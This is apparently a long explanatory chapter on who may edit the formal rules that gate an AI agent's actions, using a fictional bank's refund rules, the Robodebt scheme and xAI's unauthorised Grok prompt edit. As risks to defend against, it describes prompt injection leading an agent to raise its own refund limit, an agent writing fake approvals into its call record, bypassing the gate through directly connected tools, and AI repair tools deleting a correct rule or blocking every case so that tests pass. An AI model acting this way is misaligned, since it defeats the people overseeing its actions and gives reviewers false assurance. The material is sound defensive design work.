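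## Deciding who may change which rule

Accuracy figures apply to the rules as they stood when tested. A later edit can change what the gate allows, so an organisation also has to decide who may edit which rules. The bank needs someone who can raise the refund limit, someone who can add an exception for business customers and someone who can switch the gate off, and these may be different people.

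### Authority, competence and permission

An editor needs three things:

- Authority is the right to decide what the policy is. For refunds, the bank's compliance team has it.
- Competence is the ability to see what a change to the formal rule will do.
- Permission is the technical ability to make the change, usually through an account with the right settings.

An engineer may have the competence and permission to change a rule but not the authority. Suppose an engineer notices that the gate blocks several refunds of about $2,800 every day and raises the limit to $3,000. The new rule works as intended, but nobody responsible for refunds has agreed to it.

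A lack of competence is harder to notice, because the edit looks right to the person making it. AWS gives the example of a shop that allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. Because the exception blocks discounts, narrowing it allows more of them, even though the longer rule looks stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, people judged only 45% of formal specifications correctly, so a job title is weak evidence of this kind of competence.

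Now suppose the compliance team discovers on a Friday evening that fraudsters are requesting refunds of $490, just under the amount that needs approval. The team decides to lower the threshold to $200 and knows which number to change, but only an engineer who is away until Monday can publish the edit, so the losses continue all weekend. Delays like this also tempt people to share passwords, after which no one can tell from the log who made a change.

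Software keeps good records of who has permission to change a rule, but poor records of who has the authority to decide on the change. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can establish that an AI agent had technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. The same applies to human editors. The bank's log can prove that an account was able to change the refund limit, but someone has to record separately who decided on the new limit.

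### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that demanded repayment of welfare benefits. It relied on income averaging, which The New Daily (2023) describes as a comparison of the income people had reported with tax-office data. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but averaging spread income evenly over a longer period. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and received benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns them $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing, so they appear to owe money.

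The Department of Human Services set out the scheme's main features in a June 2014 minute that did not identify legislation as a barrier, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. The Department of Social Services sought its own legal advice and was told in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The government introduced the scheme the next year anyway. It wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people before ending the scheme in 2020, after the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful.

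A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not calculate income as the Social Security Act required, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's regulator of banks and insurers. By then, the government had reduced every debt based on averaging to zero.

The department was technically able to apply averaging, but only Parliament could change how the act calculated income. Formal rules translated perfectly from the department's instructions would have raised the same unlawful debts and passed tests based on those instructions. For rules that implement a statute, somebody therefore has to record which provision supports each rule, and a lawyer has to be able to stop a rule that no provision supports.

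A required signature might not have been enough. In the preface to the inquiry's report, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023), the Commissioner describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis, and public servants eager to oblige ministers who wanted savings. A lawyer who answers to the people seeking the savings is under the same pressure, so somebody outside that line of management should give the approval.

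### The Grok prompt edit

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before each conversation. In a post reproduced by Neowin, xAI dated the edit to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May but didn't name the editor. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its internal policies and core values.

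xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but it "was circumvented in this incident", according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). On this account, the editor lacked the authority to make the change but had the system permission, or found a way to get it. If the system lets an edit go live without a review, the process depends on editors choosing to follow it.

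The statement, which IT-Online reprints, promised three controls. They would have had different effects on an edit like this one:

- Publishing the system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, lets outsiders comment on every change. They can detect an unauthorised edit only if the published prompt is the one actually in use.
- Extra checks to ensure that employees can't modify the prompt without review could have prevented the edit, provided that software enforces them.
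- A monitoring team working around the clock could have shortened the incident by noticing bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In July, American lawmakers wrote to ask the company which of the promised checks it had put in place (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025).

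The standard protection against a lone editor is separation of duties, which means that nobody can both make and approve a change. An insider then needs an accomplice. Robodebt shows that insiders can find accomplices, but separation of duties would have stopped one person acting alone at 3:15 in the morning.

### Edit rights by role

The table applies these ideas to the bank. "Decide" means to settle what the policy should be, and "approve" means the change can't go live without this person's agreement.

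| Change | Policy staff | Lawyer | Engineer | Security reviewer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A value within set limits | Decide and edit, because the limits contain a mistake | Approves the limits but not each value, because the law rarely turns on the difference | Does not edit, because the number is a policy choice | Checks the log afterwards, because prior review would cause more delay than it is worth | Suggests values, because it can search many records |
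| A new exception | Decide, because it changes who gets what | Approves, because an exception may be unlawful | Writes and tests it, because it may interact with other rules | Approves if it loosens a rule, because fraudsters look for exceptions | Drafts it, because people can check a draft |
| A variable's description | Decide, because they know what the term means in practice | Approves if the term comes from a law or contract, because the bank can't redefine it | Tests it, because the rules will look unchanged | Approves, because a language model may obey instructions hidden in the text | Drafts it, because it can list unclear cases |
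| A new rule | Decide, because it is new policy | Approves, because it may conflict with the law | Writes and tests it, because this takes technical skill | Approves, because a new permission opens access | Drafts it, because people can check a draft |
| The gate itself | Request changes only, because a change may affect every rule | Advises on legal duties such as record-keeping, because the change itself is technical | Makes the change, because this takes technical skill | Approves, because engineers should not approve their own work | Has no part, because the gate exists to limit it |

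The first row applies only if someone has set the limits. The bank might let compliance staff move Rule B's threshold anywhere between $200 and $500. A typing error could then inconvenience supervisors but couldn't release a $5,000 refund without approval. Moving the threshold above $500 would need the same approvals as a new rule.

The last row covers the gate's code, how tools are connected to the agent, and changes to the table of edit rights. Tool connections are included because AWS's gate checks only the tool calls that pass through it, so an engineer who connects a tool directly to the agent bypasses every rule without editing any of them. Changes to the table belong in this row because someone who can grant themselves a role can make any other change.

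In a small organisation, one person can fill several of the five roles, as long as the person who writes a change is not the only one who approves it.

### Why a variable's description needs protection

In a system that checks a chatbot's answers, a language model uses the description to turn a customer's words into facts, so rewording the description can change the verdict. An organisation might overlook this and let anyone improve the wording, because a description looks like documentation.

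The parental-leave rule is `tenureMonths >= 12`, and the variable is described as "months of full-time work". Suppose somebody changes that description to "months since the employee joined". An employee with two years of part-time work then asks the chatbot about leave, and it replies that they can take it. Before the change, the system would have rejected that reply. Now the language model records 24 months, so the system accepts the reply.

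The rule itself hasn't changed, so a solver comparing the old and new versions would find them equivalent. Tests that supply facts directly, such as `tenureMonths = 24`, would also give the same results. Only a test that describes a part-time employee in ordinary language could expose the mistake.

The enforcement gate has the same weakness wherever the agent's language model fills in a field that requires judgement, such as the airline's "explicit request" field. Changing that field's description from "the customer asked for compensation" to "the customer is unhappy about costs" would allow payments that the policy forbids.

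### Central limits and local freedom

A large organisation can let local teams write some rules within limits that only a central team can edit. In Cedar and Dogwood, prohibitions override permissions, so the central team can write its limits as prohibitions and leave the permissions to local teams. AWS recommends prohibitions for compliance requirements and restrictions that nobody should override.

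The bank's current rules don't fully do this, because Rule A's $2,500 limit is part of a permission. If the business-banking team adds a permission for refunds of any size, Rule A won't stop a $9,000 refund that a supervisor has approved. To make $2,500 a limit for every team, the central team has to write it as a prohibition:

```
forbid issue_refund
when   amount > 2500
```

Local teams can then choose their own hours and smaller refund limits, and a mistake in one of their permissions can't release a refund larger than the prohibition allows. This works only if the system prevents them from editing or deleting the prohibition.

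The limit also covers only the tool it names. If a local team permits a new tool called `issue_goodwill_credit`, the agent can use it to pay out $9,000 despite the limit. The central team therefore has to decide which tools local teams may connect, as well as which rules they may write.

Local prohibitions can also block actions the central team has permitted. For example, a local team that carelessly forbids changes to accounts can block a central rule that allows accounts to be frozen after a theft. No permission in Cedar can override a prohibition, so the central team can't prevent this by writing a stronger permission. It can restrict local prohibitions to local tools and test every change against a list of actions that must always stay possible.

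OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, instead ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI (2025) set out the following levels in the October 2025 edition:

| Level | Source | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a system message | OpenAI |
| Developer | Companies that build on the model, and defaults in the Spec | OpenAI, and developers for the defaults |
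| User | People using the product, and defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and developers, and users for the defaults |
| Guideline | The Spec | Developers and users, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the model's own messages | Not an instruction unless a higher level grants it authority |

The current edition, dated 29 October 2026, keeps this order. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with an earlier edition and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports OpenAI's own description, in which the company sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

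Ranking rules by author solves the problem of careless local bans, because a developer's ban can't cancel something OpenAI requires at the system level. In Cedar, the ban would override the requirement. But enforcement is less reliable under the Spec. Cedar's gate computes its result from the rules, while the Spec's order holds only as far as a trained model follows it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

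Moving a rule to another level can weaken it as much as rewriting it can. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 edition moved a principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but cites an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference because of what users could already do. In an organisation with layered rules, only the owners of the higher layer should be able to move a rule out of it.

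### Letting more people tighten rules than loosen them

An organization could let many people tighten rules but only a few loosen them. Tightening a refund limit can't release an improper refund, and a solver can check whether a change to rules written in Cedar tightens or loosens them. In AWS's analysis of the shop's edit, the new rules are "more permissive" for bulk discounts and "equivalent" for refunds. A bank could let team leaders publish changes that only block more actions and require a second approver for all other changes. But the analysis doesn't cover conditions on past actions, so somebody would have to judge most changes to Rule B without it.

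Blocking an action can do serious harm, though. Suppose a customer calls because a thief is emptying their account, and no supervisor is on duty. The agent could freeze the account immediately, except that a team leader has recently required a supervisor's approval for every account change. In a benefits office, a stricter rule about evidence could cut off rent money for someone who qualifies, and an appeal could take months.

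OpenAI gives developers broad latitude, trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive. This is reasonable for a shopping assistant, whose users can go to another shop, but not for a welfare office, whose applicants can't apply elsewhere.

A mistaken block may also not show up in the log. AWS's gate removes a tool from the agent's list if the rules would always deny it, so the agent's language model doesn't try to call it. If an editor blocks a tool entirely by mistake, the log will therefore contain no denied calls that could alert anyone.

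When a rule depends on past actions, blocking one action can even allow another. Suppose the bank forbids refunds on any account that the agent has flagged for fraud earlier in the session. Somebody then forbids the agent to flag accounts, perhaps because it flags too many. Although this edit only adds a prohibition, the gate now allows refunds that it used to block, because the record no longer contains any flags.

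Whether a change loosens or tightens the rules also depends on whose actions they control. Robodebt let a department demand money on weaker evidence. This change would loosen a gate that controls the department's actions, although the people who received the demands experienced it as a harsher benefits rule.

Delegating a change that tightens a rule is therefore reasonable when the blocked action can wait or a person can still carry it out. Delegation is even safer if the change expires. AWS lists emergency shutdowns among the uses of prohibitions, and one of its examples compares a date with the current time, so an editor could write an expiry time into the rule. A duty manager could then stop all refunds for 24 hours, giving the policy's owner a day to decide whether to keep the block.

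### Broad and narrow editing

One reason to let many people edit the rules is speed, as with the $490 refunds. Another is to keep policy owners in charge. If compliance staff have to describe each change to an engineer, the engineer may misunderstand it, and the staff can't easily tell. People close to individual cases also tend to notice faults early. For almost five years, ministers dismissed or ignored concerns about Robodebt from victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government that replaced those ministers issued the statement, but the court's ruling supports the critics.

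Supporters of narrow editing worry about interactions that no single editor sees. Suppose the business-banking team permits refunds of any size to business customers, relying on Rule B to require a supervisor's approval. In the same week, another team exempts customers with a personal account manager from Rule B, relying on Rule A's limit of $2,500. Each edit is defensible given the rules its author read, but together they let a business customer with an account manager receive a refund of any size without approval. A central prohibition above $2,500 would contain the damage, but only if someone had already thought to set that limit.

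Every additional editor adds a person who could abuse the right to change rules and an account that an attacker could steal. For example, an employee who can raise the refund limit could raise it to benefit a friend who is a customer.

Much of this disagreement disappears if many people can propose changes but few can approve them. OpenAI handles the Model Spec this way. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can comment or propose a change, and a broad group from different functions approves the final text. Dozens of people have contributed wording. OpenAI's reason is that nobody can keep the full set of behaviours, the training process and the consequences in their head.

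That arrangement works better for a document that OpenAI revises every few months than for a refund limit that has to change on a Friday evening. Approvers who see every small edit may also stop reading carefully. AWS calls this problem approval fatigue when it affects people who have to confirm an agent's actions. Letting policy staff change values within set limits avoids both problems and leaves approvers more time for new exceptions and rules, where interactions between rules are more likely.

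### AI agents as rule editors

AI systems already draft many of these changes. Pogorelec reports that after a company deploys its rules with AWS's Greenlight, it can supply records of recent agent activity, and the service proposes updates. Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes a feature that proposes repairs after failed tests. The customer has to approve each repair before it takes effect. AWS's *Use Kiro CLI with an Automated Reasoning policy* describes an AI assistant that edits the policy model while a person can review the differences on screen. After approving changes on screen, the reviewer has to tell the assistant to reload the policy, or it may continue from an outdated copy.

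A language model may well be better than a compliance officer at working out what a change to a formal rule does. This is a good reason to let it draft rules and look for mistakes in other people's drafts. But it has no authority to decide the bank's policy, and an agent should not have permission to approve changes to a rule that binds it.

If the agent can approve its own rules, a malicious instruction in an email or a tool's reply can cause it to raise the refund limit and then issue the refund. The gate would correctly enforce the new limit, so it would give no more protection than the model itself.

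Honest mistakes are a problem too, because records of an agent's work show only some of a rule's effects. Suppose the log contains 200 blocked refunds between $500 and $600. Raising Rule B's threshold to $600 would allow all of them and make the agent look more efficient. But the log doesn't include fraud that the threshold deterred. A person who knows why the bank chose $500 can take that into account.

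Using a second AI agent as the approver helps only somewhat. It may catch errors the first agent missed, but a hidden instruction in a document they both read can influence both, and similar models tend to misread a policy in the same way. The second agent could safely be allowed to send proposals back for revision, with a person still approving whatever passes.

Mowshowitz points to a new note in OpenAI's current Model Spec that a model should not get around prohibitions through delegation or indirect action, which would cover an agent that asks another agent to loosen its rules. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that preferences a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. An agent should therefore not conclude from 50 approved refunds that the supervisor no longer wants to be asked.

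Since models don't follow the Spec perfectly, the bank should also make such edits technically impossible. Besides blocking the agent's account from the rules, the bank should prevent the agent from editing vari descriptions, connecting new tools or logging in to the approval screen as a supervisor, since any of these could have the same effect as editing a rule. The agent must also be unable to write to the record of past calls. Rule B checks that record for a supervisor's approval, so an agent that could add an entry could approve its own refunds without changing any rule.

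## Taking one rule change from proposal to release

Suppose two people on the bank's compliance team each want to change Rule B, which blocks a refund above $500 unless a supervisor has given approval for that charge within the last 30 minutes. Edit 1 lowers the threshold to $300, because many mistaken refunds were between $300 and $500. Edit 2 deletes the words "for that charge", because the editor thinks they are unnecessary. The sentence would then be "A refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval within the last 30 minutes", which most readers would take to mean the same as before.

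### The semantic difference

A text comparison marks the words that changed between two versions. It shows one new number for Edit 1 and one deleted line of the formal rule, `input.charge_id: context.input.charge_id`, for Edit 2. Edit 1 looks more serious because it changes an amount of money.

The semantic difference compares what the two versions allow. Let A_old be the set of situations in which the old rules allow an action, and A_new the corresponding set for the new rules. A situation consists of a tool call and the record of earlier calls, because Rule B depends on both.

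- Newly allowed actions are A_new \ A_old, the situations in the new set but not the old.
- Newly blocked actions are A_old \ A_new, the situations in the old set but not the new.

If both are empty, the versions are equivalent, however different their wording. These are the results for some refunds at 10:00, with every approval ten minutes old:

| Refund | Current rules | With Edit 1 | With Edit 2 |
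|---|---|---|---|
| $400, no approval | allowed | blocked | allowed |
| $400, this charge approved | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| $900, no approval | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| $900, this charge approved | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| $900, only another charge approved | blocked | blocked | allowed |

Edit 1 allows nothing that was blocked before, because every refund the old Rule B blocks is above $500, and therefore above $300, and the exception has not changed. The edit newly blocks refunds above $300 and up to $500 that are made between 9:00 and 17:00 without an approval for that charge. Outside those hours, Rule A already leaves every refund blocked.

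Edit 2 blocks nothing new, because an approval for the right charge still counts. But it allows refunds above $500 and up to $2,500 that no supervisor has approved, as long as a supervisor recently approved a refund on a different charge. Suppose a supervisor approves a $600 refund on a hotel charge at 10:00. At 10:10 the agent can refund $900 on another charge, and until 10:30 it can do the same for any number of charges in that session.

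Rules about past actions often contain a line like the one Edit 2 deletes. An example rule in AWS's documentation permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent looked up within the past hour. Without the line that matches the account numbers, the agent could look up one account and then transfer to any other.

The bank should also release the two edits separately, because their effects interact. Under Edit 1 alone, a $400 refund needs an approval for its own charge. With both edits, an approval for any charge is enough, so together they block fewer refunds between $300 and $500 than Edit 1 does alone.

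### Computing the difference

A solver can determine whether a new version of a Cedar rule is looser or stricter, but Rule B depends on past actions, which Cedar's analysis does not cover. InfoQ's account of Dogwood suggests a partial workaround. Before each decision, Dogwood reduces a condition on past actions to one field, fills in that field from the record, and passes it to Cedar. An engineer could likewise replace the condition with a true-or-false variable and have a solver try both values.

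For Edit 1, both versions use the same variable:

```
old:  forbid when amount > 500 unless approved_same
new:  forbid when amount > 300 unless approved_same
```

The solver can then confirm, for every amount, that the new version only blocks more refunds. Edit 2 replaces `approved_same` with `approved_any`, which the solver treats as unrelated. It would include the impossible case where a supervisor has approved this charge but no charge at all, and would wrongly report that Edit 2 newly blocks some refunds. The engineer has to add the fact that `approved_same` implies `approved_any`. The solver then reports only newly allowed refunds, including the $900 one.

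AWS Greenlight, announced on 1 December 2026 and still in preview, may make some of this work unnecessary, because its solver checks for conflicts between rules and for ways an agent could exceed its approved access. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson says that the solver checks every order in which an agent could call its tools to find any that break the rules, and that the rules can depend on earlier steps.

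Even a complete search of this kind could miss the problem with Edit 2, because the $900 refund no longer breaks a rule once the words "for that charge" are gone. The bank therefore has to state the requirement a second time, in a place where the editor of Rule B can't change it: "No refund above $500 without a recent approval for the same charge." A solver or a set of tests can then check each new version against that statement. AWS already offers a similar check for policies on access to its cloud resources, in which software tests each policy against security standards that the organisation specifies.

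Dickson also notes that the proofs assume tools report accurately, and advises treating every result of the form "verified, provided that ..." as a list of conditions the customer still has to check.

### Tests and recorded calls

Edit 2 fails one of the bank's existing tests, which checks that the gate blocks a $1,200 refund when the only approval is for a different charge. Under Edit 2, the gate allows the refund.

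Edit 1 also fails the test that expects an unapproved $500 refund to go through. Here the policy has changed, so the policy's owner should change the expected answer and add two new cases, $300 and $301. The approver needs to see changes to the tests too. Otherwise the author of Edit 2 could make the failing test pass by changing its expected answer from "blocked" to "allowed".

The next step is to apply the new version to recorded calls. For Edit 1, the right thing to check is Greenlight's list of the calls that a change would block. If the list contains 60 refunds a day, supervisors may get up to 60 more requests a day, and the bank can decide whether they have time to read them properly.

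The list would be empty for Edit 2. Pogorelec does not mention a matching list of calls that a change would newly allow, so the bank may have to produce one by running previously denied calls through the new version. Hedera's *Record/Replay* describes a tool outside AWS that can replay recorded events under a different policy, but only as a dry run.

Finding no newly allowed calls in the records would be weak evidence that Edit 2 is safe. The agent is presumably instructed to get an approval for each charge, so it would rarely have tried anything else, but an attacker who discovers the gap would exploit it.

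### Log-only operation

In log-only mode, the gate evaluates a rule on live traffic and records the result without acting on it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes running a single rule this way alongside active rules. The gate counts how often each log-only rule matches a call and how often it would have changed the decision. According to AWS, rules about past actions can also run in this mode. New rules are active by default, so an editor who forgets to change the setting puts an untested rule into force within seconds.

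For Edit 1, the bank adds the $300 version as a log-only rule beside the current one. Each unapproved refund between the two thresholds counts as a changed decision. Some would still go through later, because an agent the gate actually blocked could ask a supervisor and try again.

The same method gives a misleading result for Edit 2. If the bank adds the looser version beside the current rule, the current rule still blocks the $900 refund because a prohibition overrides everything else. The looser version therefore changes no decisions. AWS calls the number of changed decisions the key signal for activating a rule and explains that a sustained zero means activation will not block current traffic. That is true of Edit 2, but the danger is that it allows refunds the current rule blocks, which happens only after somebody removes the current rule.

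The bank can measure this by writing a log-only rule that describes exactly the refunds Edit 2 would newly allow:

```
forbid issue_refund            (log-only)
when   09:00 <= time_now <= 17:00
and    500 < amount <= 2500
and    within the last 30 minutes
       request_approval for any charge
       returned approved = true
unless within the last 30 minutes
       request_approval for the same charge_id
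       returned approved = true
```

This rule would not change any decisions either, but the gate also counts matches, and each match is an attempt that Edit 2 would have allowed.

AWS suggests using days or weeks of real traffic to choose the threshold for a trained detector, such as one for violent content. In its example, the editor runs a rule in log-only mode with a threshold of 0.7, then lowers the threshold to 0.65 and activates the rule in a single command. The recorded scores may justify the new threshold, but the rule has never run in log-only mode with it. It would be safer to run the final version in that mode, at least briefly, before activating it.

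### Approving a fixed version

An approval is useful only if the version that goes live is the one the approver read. For Automated Reasoning checks, *Prove It, Part 3* (Chunawala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) recommends saving each finished policy as a numbered version that nobody can edit. The live service can then use version 1, for example, while the team keeps working on a draft. To save a version, the user must supply a hash of the draft, a short code computed from the draft's contents that changes if the contents change. The bank could store this hash with the approver's signature and compare it with the hash of the released version.

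However, AWS's interface has a "force" option that deletes a policy and all its versions and tests, so the bank should keep copies elsewhere. It can store numbered copies of the gate's rules the same way.

Chunawala and colleagues also recommend updating the source document and regenerating the policy when business rules change. They write that the document and the AI's behaviour then "cannot fall out of sync". But a service using version 1 will keep using it until somebody switches to version 2. The language model may also translate unchanged sentences differently when the policy is regenerated. If the bank regenerated everything to make Edit 1, the new Rule A might have "less than 2500" where the old one had "at most 2500". The comparison therefore has to cover every rule, even if only one sentence changed.

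Under the bank's division of edit rights, compliance staff can make Edit 1 alone because $300 is within their limits. Edit 2 changes an exception, so it needs further approvals. The second approver should first see the semantic difference as a case: "A supervisor approves a $600 refund on one charge. Ten minutes later, the agent refunds $900 on another. Should this go through?" Someone who knows the refund policy can answer that without reading Dogwood, and is less likely to mistake Edit 2 for a minor change of wording and approve it.

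### Staged release and rollback

The bank can release Edit 1 in stages, beginning with one call centre. AWS's *Policy Overview* explains that a rule applies to every gateway attached to the same policy engine if the rule's scope matches the request. The scope of the new $300 rule can therefore be limited to one gateway at first. Staging a looser rule takes an extra step, because the old prohibition must stop applying at that gateway but stay in force everywhere else.

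During the first stage, the bank should track how long customers wait for approvals and how many give up. It also has to decide how to handle refunds already in progress. If the agent promised a customer a $400 refund at 9:59 and Edit 1 takes effect at 10:00, the gate will block the refund until a supervisor approves it.

The order of the steps matters because changes take a few seconds to apply. For Edit 1, the bank should activate the $300 version first and then move the $500 version to log-only. Both versions then apply for a few seconds, which does no harm. In the reverse order, no rule would require an approval for a short time, and a $2,500 refund could go through without one.

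Keeping the old version in log-only mode makes it easy to restore. If the bank releases Edit 2, the old version also logs each refund it would have blocked, so the bank can review the refunds that went through only because of the edit. Reactivating the old version is enough to undo Edit 2, because it immediately overrides the looser one, but undoing Edit 1 requires reactivating the $500 version and then deactivating the $300 one.

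Rolling back a rule changes only future decisions. If the rule has already issued a wrong refund, the money has left the bank and somebody has to try to recover it. Dickson advises keeping a person present for any action that cannot be undone until people trust the rule. Dickson also advises naming an owner for each rule, as companies do for firewall rules.

### Emergency changes

Some changes, such as lowering the threshold to $200 during the Friday-evening fraud, can't wait for a week of log-only operation. A duty manager should be able to make that change immediately, without the preview, the log-only period or any second approval. The system still saves the old version and records who made the change and why.

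At Monday's review, somebody does the work that the manager skipped. They calculate the difference, look at the refunds that the gate blocked over the weekend, and complete the legitimate ones. The policy's owner decides whether to keep the threshold at $200, choose another value or restore $500. Any expiry date on the emergency rule should fall a day or two after the review is due, because an earlier date could remove the protection while the fraud is still going on.

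Emergencies that call for looser rules are more dangerous. Suppose the approval tool breaks, so every refund above $500 fails and angry customers are waiting. Moving Rule B to log-only would restore service but also release refunds of up to $2,500 without approval. It would be safer for staff to handle those refunds by hand, with a supervisor present, until the tool works again. If the bank needs to loosen a rule quickly, two people should agree to the change. If an earlier approved version would solve the problem, they should return to it instead of writing a new one under pressure.

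AWS uses the name "log-only mode" for both a setting on a single rule and a setting on the whole policy engine, so an operator could easily choose the wrong one. With the engine in log-only mode, the gate denies nothing, so the default-deny protection is lost along with Rules A and B. Chunawala and colleagues recommend the engine-wide setting for a first trial, but an operator who chose it to deactivate one faulty rule would leave the agent free to make any transfer its tools can carry out. Only the people who may switch off the gate should be able to put the engine in log-only mode.

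### Rules fitted to the tests

In June 2026, AWS introduced two automated workflows for the policy models behind Automated Reasoning checks. One takes the current policy, one to five source documents and optional written instructions. It drafts changes to the policy, runs the saved tests, and revises the changes until the tests pass. A person then reviews the proposed changes and the test results, and accepts or discards the changes.

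AWS demonstrates the workflow on a parental leave policy. The policy wrongly approves a claim that a part-time employee with eight months' service qualifies, because one rule grants leave to anyone with at least six months' service, including part-time staff. The workflow adds a rule that part-time employees are not eligible, but it also deletes the rule that grants leave after six months. All four tests pass, and the walkthrough has the user accept the change.

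AWS describes the deleted rule as the only one that supported the part-time employee's claim. Unless another rule grants leave to full-time staff, the system can no longer confirm that a full-time employee with two years' service qualifies, so it would stop approving a correct answer. The better repair was to keep the rule and add "full-time" as a condition. The same post advises reviewers to trust the test results over the list of changes, but in this example the deletion appears in the list and its effect does not appear in the test results.

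AWS warns that changing a rule to make tests pass can make it less faithful to its source document. Its guide to Kiro, an AI assistant that edits policies, gives a more extreme example. When asked to fix one test of a homework policy, Kiro may propose a rule that passes the test by making every submission unacceptable.

The main safeguard is a set of held-out test cases, which the bank has to store separately from the policy because the workflow uses the tests saved with it. One case about a full-time employee with two years' service would have exposed the deletion. AWS also suggests comparing the policy's accuracy score, which measures how faithfully the rules match the document, before and after the change. Deleting a correct rule may not change that score, because the remaining rules may all be accurate. The coverage score, which measures how much of the document the policy represents,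 is more likely to fall, so reviewers should compare both.

The other workflow rewrites variable descriptions and merges variables that seem to overlap. It needs no tests or source document. In AWS's example, the policy has two variables for length of service, one described as "how long the employee has worked in months". The workflow merges them and describes the result as the number of complete months of *continuous* employment. This changes the answer for an employee who worked for two years, left, and came back four months ago. The employer may have intended the new description, but choosing it is a policy decision. A case about a returning employee, written in ordinary language, would put that decision to the policy's owner.

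### Past behaviour turned into permission

According to CBINEWS, AWS expects fewer cases to need a person as the rules improve through changes that Greenlight proposes from agent records. This would save time if those cases were routine, but some cases are escalated because the bank wants a person to look at them.

A record of an action doesn't show that the policy allowed it. Suppose the bank ran its gate in log-only mode for a month before enforcing anything, and agents often obtained an approval for one charge and then refunded two or three others for the same customer. Nobody complained, because the extra refunds benefited the customers. Software looking for normal behaviour could infer that one approval covers several charges, and propose Edit 2.

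Before using records to propose rules, the bank should therefore ask someone who knows the policy to label a sample of the calls as right or wrong, and remove any calls connected with fraud or complaints. Each proposed permission should also cite the sentence of the written policy that supports it. No sentence supports Edit 2, because the bank's policy requires an approval "for that charge". If the team still thinks the behaviour was sensible, the policy's owner can change that sentence before the team adds the permission.

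### Approvals given by habit

AWS's post on refinement says it replaces several rounds of editing by hand with a single step of review and approval. The reviewer sees that every test has passed, next to a button that accepts the change. Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, told CBINEWS that people who approve an agent's actions one at a time eventually miss things. People who approve rules probably do too.

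The bank can reserve careful review for proposals that would allow something the current rules block. For each of these, the software should show the reviewer a newly allowed case and ask whether to allow or block it before showing the test results or the accept button. If the reviewer answers "block", the proposal goes back.

The bank can also plant errors such as Edit 2 among the real proposals, as in its test of reviewers, with a control that stops them from reaching the live gate. If reviewers approve the planted errors, the bank should give each reviewer fewer proposals and require a second reader until the reviewers start catching them.

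## Carrying a rule change into the learned components

At 10:00, the bank lowers Rule B's threshold from $500 to $300. Within seconds, the gate starts blocking refunds above $300 that no supervisor has approved. At 10:05, a customer asks for $400 back on a hotel charge. The agent's instructions still give the limit as $500, so its language model replies, "Yes, you'll have the money today," and calls the refund tool. The gate blocks the call. The agent can still ask a supervisor to approve the refund, but the supervisor may refuse, even though the agent has already promised the customer the money in writing.

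The formal rule is in one place, but the old number may also be in the agent's instructions, a help page the agent looks up, the examples that trained a classifier, or a model's weights (the values that training adjusts). The instructions are easy to correct because whoever releases the rule can edit them in the same release, though conversations already open may continue with the old text. Other learned components can take much more work to correct, depending on how the rule got into them.

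### Translators that rely on variable descriptions

Suppose the bank uses Automated Reasoning checks on what its website's chatbot tells customers about refunds. Because the translation of each answer depends on the variable descriptions, the threshold could be in either of two places:

```
Version 1:  approvalNeeded = (refundAmount > 500)
            refundAmount: "the refund in dollars"

Version 2:  approvalNeeded = isLargeRefund
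            isLargeRefund: "the refund is above $500"
```

The editor has to change the rule in Version 1, but the description in Version 2. In Version 2, an editor who searches only the rules for "500" will find nothing, and the translator will keep recording a $400 refund as not large. The bank can avoid this by moving numbers from descriptions into rules, where a solver can compare the old and new versions.

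AWS suggests caching results for identical or similar questions to save money. A cached answer about a $400 refund could therefore keep its old verdict after the service switches to the new policy version, so the bank should clear the cache as part of the release.

A tester can check for the old limit by submitting the sentence "Your $400 refund needs no approval." The result should change from valid to invalid. The test has to be a sentence because values entered by hand skip the translation. The bank should also repeat the test after using the AWS workflow that rewrites variable descriptions.

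A translator trained on policy data may keep the old limit after the description changes. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a small translator of this kind to replace a large, slow one. A language model extracts variables and rules from a policy document, writes customer questions and chatbot answers based on them, and translates these into logic.

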